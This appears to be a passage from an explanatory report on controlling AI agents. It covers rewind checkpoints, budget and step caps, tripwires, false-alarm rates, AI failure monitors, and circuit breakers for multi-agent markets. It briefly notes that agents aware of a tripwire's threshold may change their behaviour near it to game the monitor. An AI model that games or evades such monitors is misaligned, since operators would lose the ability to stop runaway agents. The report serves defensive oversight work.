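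*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a checkpoint system for agents that work on files. The system saves the files and the agent's history each time the model makes a decision. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and history from that checkpoint, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

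The system raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8% on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks, but only from 78.7% to 83.1% on an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. The smaller gain is probably a better guide to everyday work, because Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench themselves and many of its tasks involve steps that ordinary tools can't undo, such as deleting a column from a database.

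Zhuang and colleagues also tested agents on 50 runs that had failed the same check five times in a row. Agents that could rewind completed 30% of them, while agents that had to continue from where they were stuck completed 8%. Both groups received the same prompt to try something different.

An incomplete rewind can be worse than none. When the system restored the agent's history but not its files, the success rate on MettleBench was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents that never rewound, probably because the files no longer matched the restored history.

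That result matters because AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services, such as payments and sent messages. If an agent pays an invoice, gets stuck and rewinds to a point before the payment, it may pay again unless its note mentions the payment. Unique payment numbers, like those that make retries safe, would prevent this.

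A harness can make some outside actions reversible for a short time by holding emails for ten minutes or payments until the end of the day. Permissions and caps on the amount are the main protection for actions it can't delay.

### Unfinished tasks

Step caps also stop agents that would have succeeded. Without rewinding, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 completed similar shares of MettleBench tasks, 62.2% and 59.8%. But GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 recorded events per task, counting model outputs and tool results, while GLM-5.1 averaged 324.8. A cap of 150 events would not affect an average GPT-5.4 run but would stop an average GLM-5.1 run before it was half finished. Operators therefore need to base the cap on records of real runs and recheck it after changing models.

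A cap can also stop an agent in the middle of a task that is unsafe to leave half finished, such as moving a company's records. The handover reserve in *Bounded Loops* helps by letting the agent leave notes for whoever takes over. For tasks like this, the harness can also check that enough budget remains for a step before allowing it.

### One cap for many agents

A cap on each agent doesn't limit the total if the number of agents can grow. Suppose every agent can spend $100 and start three child agents with the same rights. After five generations of children, there are 364 agents, which can spend $36,400 in total while each stays within its cap.

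The harness can prevent this by taking each child's budget out of its parent's. An agent with $100 might then give two children $30 each and keep $40, and their combined budget stays at $100 even if the children create more agents. A limit on the number of children is still useful, because 1,000 agents with ten cents each could overload a shared database.

Permissions need a similar rule. In Narasimha's design, an agent working for a user can do only what both the agent and the user have permission to do. If the same rule applied between a parent agent and the child agents it starts, a parent without permission to delete files could not start a child that had it.

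A company-wide spending cap limits the total, but a single looping agent can use up the whole budget and stop all the others. OpenAI also lets customers set limits for individual projects. If ten projects have limits of $1,000 each and the company has a limit of $4,000, a loop in one project can use at most a quarter of the company's budget.

A company cannot set limits for other organizations' agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between different organizations' agents can cause failures that no single organization can control. If 100 companies each have an agent that sends ten requests a minute to the same small supplier, every agent may be within its own limit while the supplier receives 1,000 requests a minute. The supplier can protect its system by capping the total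 it accepts, but some of the agents will then get no answer.

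## When should a tripwire halt an agent?

A fixed cap has to leave room for long legitimate tasks, so a failing agent can do a lot of damage before reaching it. A tripwire can stop the agent sooner because it watches for a sign of trouble and triggers an alert or a halt. Its designer has to choose four things:

- **Signal.** What the software measures, such as failed attempts to repair the same record.
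- **Threshold.** The value that triggers the tripwire, such as 20 failures.
- **Action.** What happens next, such as pausing the agent and notifying its operator.
- **Restart rule.** What has to change before the agent continues, such as a person correcting the record.

With these settings, the accounting agent that spent about $50,000 on a corrupted ledger entry would have stopped after spending about $66, assuming each failure used one call at the average price.

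### Choosing a signal

Repeated identical calls are an unreliable sign that an agent is stuck in a loop, though they are easy to count. An agent waiting for a long job may have good reason to check its status every minute, and a stuck agent may vary each attempt slightly. Counting failures on the same object avoids both problems. Narasimha proposes handing a problem to a person after repeated failed repairs of one object, repeated refusals by the permission system, or a change that doesn't improve the measurement that prompted it. In one of his examples, an agent keeps restarting a program when the fault is in a database, and each restart makes the outage worse.

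The operator can detect unusual spending by comparing a run with similar past ones. If 99.9% of past runs cost less than $4, a tripwire could pause the agent at $4 even though its cap is $100. An attempt at a forbidden action is also a useful signal. Even though the harness has already blocked the action, the attempt suggests that the agent may be confused or under attack.

Some problems are visible only across several actions. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. One transfer looks normal, but five in a row suggest somebody is splitting a large payment to stay below a reporting limit.

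An agent's stated confidence is a poor signal for when to halt it, since agents often can't tell when they are wrong. An agent that knows the tripwire's threshold may also change its behavior near it, as traders do in the magnet effect, when they rush to trade before a circuit breaker halts the market. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends hiding monitoring details from agents to prevent this gaming.

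### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 in 10,000 agent runs is a runaway, and a tripwire halts 95% of runaways but also 1% of ordinary runs. In a million runs, it halts 95 of the 100 runaways and 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary runs. So 95 of its 10,094 halts, or about 1 in 106, stop a runaway.

With about 105 false halts for every genuine one, halting is worthwhile if a genuine halt prevents more than 105 times the harm that a false one causes. If a false halt wastes $5 of work, a genuine one has to prevent more than about $525 of damage. If a false halt ruins a $500 job, a genuine one has to prevent more than about $52,500.

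A 1% limit on false alarms has to cover the whole run. A tripwire that checks 100 times, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, would halt 63% of ordinary runs. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets one target for all the checks together, such as requiring that 90% of the runs that would succeed pass every check. The paper's software then divides the permitted false alarms among the early rounds of the task.

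### Pauses and second checks

A short pause makes most false alarms cheap. Suppose each alarm freezes the agent for a minute while a second check runs, and only a confirmed alarm leads to a full halt. The second check confirms 95% of genuine alarms. The table shows the results per million runs, depending on how many false alarms it also confirms:

| Design | Full halts | Genuine halts | Runaways missed |
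|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10,094 | 95 (1 in 106) | 5 |
| Second check confirms 1% of false alarms | 190 | 90 (about 1 in 2) | 10 |
| Second check confirms half of false alarms | 5,090 | 90 (1 in 56) | 10 |

If a person spends ten minutes on each full halt, the better second check cuts that work from about 1,680 hours to 32. The pauses take up 168 hours of agents' time. However, the number of missed runaways doubles, because both checks have to detect the problem.

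A second check may repeat the first one's mistakes if both are built on the same model, as in the last row. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which three different AI monitors outperformed three copies of one monitor by a factor of 2.4, using the same amount of computing.

The response can also become stricter in stages. An agent might first lose permission to change anything, then pause, then lose all access. Marín and Chaudhary propose controls that can only tighten, with a kill switch as the last resort, so that an attacker cannot trick the system into relaxing its limits. But after enough false alarms, an agent that runs for weeks might barely be able to work until a person resets it.

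Marín and Chaudhary say they prefer false alarms to missed dangers. Yet the part of their system that learns thresholds assigns a penalty of 2 to a false alarm and 1 to a miss, which would seem to push the thresholds toward more misses. They leave measuring how well the system works to later research.

### Detection, decision and shutdown

Detection, decision and shutdown each add to the time it takes to stop an agent. In the Cruise collision, the decision took almost no time because the wheel-speed check triggered a stop automatically.

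When a person has to decide, that step can take far longer than the other two. Suppose an agent loses $830 a minute, about as fast as the accounting agent did:

| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Shutdown | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | 2 minutes | None | 1 minute | $2,490 |
| Alert to a person on call | 2 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 minute | $27,390 |
| Automatic stop fails and nobody acts on the alert for hours | 2 minutes | 5 hours | 1 minute | $251,490 |

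Halving the detection time would save only $830 in each case. Operators therefore gain more from making sure alerts lead to action and testing the automatic stop regularly. Knight Capital's warning emails did no good because nobody acted on them.

Shutdown can also take longer than expected, because stopping the model may leave its tools or helpers running. Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed action that revokes an agent's credentials, shuts down its program, cuts its network access and ends its open sessions. If every action requires credentials, revoking them is enough, even while the program keeps running. For agents that delegate work, Tomašev and colleagues add that the people in charge need a record of every task passed to another agent. They also call for a safe way to resume if the halt was a mistake.

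### Early warning signs

An earlier warning leaves more time to decide. The signs of strain mentioned in Chen and colleagues' survey come from *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026), which looks for runs where a coding agent notices a conflict in its own reasoning and carries on without resolving it. In one task, an agent had to work out how several variables affect one another, knowing that nothing affects a variable called U. Its analysis produced two arrows pointing at U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the rule, then simply reversed the arrows, and the run failed.

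A Claude model read the records of 44 runs by a Qwen model and flagged 15 of the 28 failures and 1 of the 16 successes. The first flag typically came 84% of the way through a run, about nine reasoning steps before the end. The Claude model had the complete record of each run, so it might do worse with an unfinished one. Counting words such as "however" and "contradicts" caught more failures but raised one more false alarm.

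When Pandya and colleagues repeated the test with a Gemma model, the difference in failure rates between flagged and unflagged runs was no longer statistically significant, partly because 13 of the 43 runs contained no written reasoning to judge.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, built a monitor that works during a run. A small language model reads the task and the agent's last eight steps, and it can raise an alarm only after the first 20 steps. Wang and colleagues tested it on four models doing coding tasks and compared it with a rule that uses only the number of steps taken:

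| Monitor | Failing runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude judge, Qwen runs | 54% | 6% |
| Word count, Qwen runs | 68% | 13% |
| Claude judge, Gemma runs | 35% | 18% |
| Wang and colleagues' monitor, strict setting | 23–35% | 5% (target) |
| Step count, strict setting | 18–35% | 5% (target) |
| Wang and colleagues' monitor, loose setting | 45–72% | 25% (target) |
| Step count, loose setting | 33–57% | 25% (target) |

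For the weakest of the four models, the step count caught as many failures as the trained monitor at the strict setting. The trained monitor still saved more computation because it raised alarms earlier.

These monitors predict failed tasks, which are much more common than runaways. One model that Wang and colleagues tested failed a third of its runs, so about three quarters of the alarms at the strict setting were correct. If the monitor were equally good at detecting a runaway that occurs once in 10,000 runs, only about 1 alarm in 1,640 would be correct.

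### Difficult tasks and failing runs

A monitor can also appear to predict failures when it only identifies difficult tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempts two programming tasks ten times each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. A monitor that ignores the runs and always rates the second task as riskier scores 0.90 for discrimination, the chance of ranking a failed run as riskier than a successful one. But it can't predict which attempts at a given task will fail, so within each task it scores 0.50, the same as guessing.

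When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55. In one dataset, the score rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Failures were easier to predict in weaker models. Among 17 models, the score was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest, so results from small models may not apply to the best current ones.

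Reading a model's internal activity did not solve the problem. Ruan and colleagues reported that simple probes of this activity could predict failure from the first round. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried similar probes on two models and got average scores of about 0.51 within tasks, which suggests that the probes may mostly detect how hard a task is. Wang and colleagues trained their monitor partly on successful and failed runs of the same task, which should make it less likely to rely on task difficulty.

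Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replayed recorded runs to find out when early stopping would let an agent solve more tasks on a fixed budget. In their main test, the monitor needed a score of about 0.84 to 0.93. That requirement applies when the goal is to save compute and a failed run wastes little more than its tokens. A much less accurate monitor could be worthwhile if a failing run might destroy a company's data.

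### After the alarm

A monitor that predicts failure accurately can still make an agent perform worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a monitor with an overall discrimination score of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning message. On a set of research questions, undoing actions reduced one model's success rate from 64% to 38%.

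Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of runs that would have succeeded but that intervention ruins. Intervention changes the success rate by pr − (1 − p)d, so it helps when p exceeds d/(r + d).

In a trial of 50 simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the warning messages raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points. The formula gives equal weight to a ruined task and a prevented disaster, so a tripwire against severe harm needs separate weights for the two outcomes.

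Neither of these interventions was a full halt, and the effect of a halt depends heavily on the restart rule. Wang and colleagues restarted agents with a fresh history and let them use or ignore the unfinished code from the interrupted run. At the loose setting, this raised one model's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% and used about 44% more tokens. Restarting without the code raised the success rate only to 66.8%.

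Keeping the unfinished code also reduced the harm from false alarms. Of the runs that would have succeeded without an interruption, 8.8% failed after restarting with the unfinished code, compared with 27.5% after restarting from scratch. Wang and colleagues had let the agent finish its current edits before stopping it. When they stopped it immediately, the failure rate with the unfinished code was 18.8%. Letting the agent finish is sensible only if its edits can do no harm before it stops.

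A restart rule also needs a limit on the number of restarts, because each one may reset the failure count.

### Halts across many agents

Tripwires on individual agents can miss problems that are visible only across the group. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose circuit breakers for markets where AI agents trade with one another. These would respond to signs such as a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or a surge in newly created tools.

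The mildest responses would be higher fees or rate limits for particular agents or parts of the market. The most severe would pause all non-essential activity. Such a pause would automatically trigger an analysis of the problem, and the market would fully reopen only after the analysis had classified it and any necessary containment was in place.

The number of agents raising alarms at the same time could be another signal. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in a given hour, about ten will raise one. Fifty alarms in the same hour would almost never happen by chance, so they probably share a cause, which might be a flaw in the agents' common model or only an outage at a service they all use.

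Tomašev and colleagues describe a framework for future networks of agents and call for prototypes that start with narrow, controllable uses. They note that developers are only beginning to explore these ideas in systems for governing agents. The closest test described so far is Kohli's simulation of AI investment advisers, which introduced a breaker together with two other changes. Pausing a whole population of agents could remove some that others depend on, as happened when trading firms switched off during the Flash Crash. Operators therefore need to decide in advance which activity is essential, and restart the rest in stages.

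### Halting or alerting by default

The right default depends mainly on how much harm an agent could do before a person responds:

| Consideration | Favors halting | Favors alerting |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Serious damage within minutes | Damage builds slowly |
| Reversibility | The next action may be permanent | A backup or rollback can undo it |
| Cost of interruption | The task can resume from a saved state | Stopping midway is dangerous or ruins the work |
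| Availability of people | Nobody may answer for hours | Someone can act at once |

Suppose 1 alarm in 106 is genuine and a person takes 30 minutes to respond. An agent losing $830 a minute would lose $24,900 during the wait, so halting at once is better if a false halt costs less than about $237. If the agent loses only $1 a minute, that threshold drops to about 29 cents.

The same monitor may need different thresholds in different jobs. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) notes that early intervention may suit a safety-critical service, while fewer false alarms may matter more in a busy customer-support system. Waiting for more evidence can improve accuracy, because the steps most relevant to a failure are few and tend to come late. But an alarm after an irreversible action is too late, so the harness should hold such actions until the check is complete.

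An operator can also set the tripwire to send an alert first and halt the agent if nobody responds within five minutes. If the agent can lose at most $100 a minute and takes a minute to shut down, it can lose at most $600 after the alert. That limit does not apply to runaways the tripwire misses, so the agent still needs a fixed cap.
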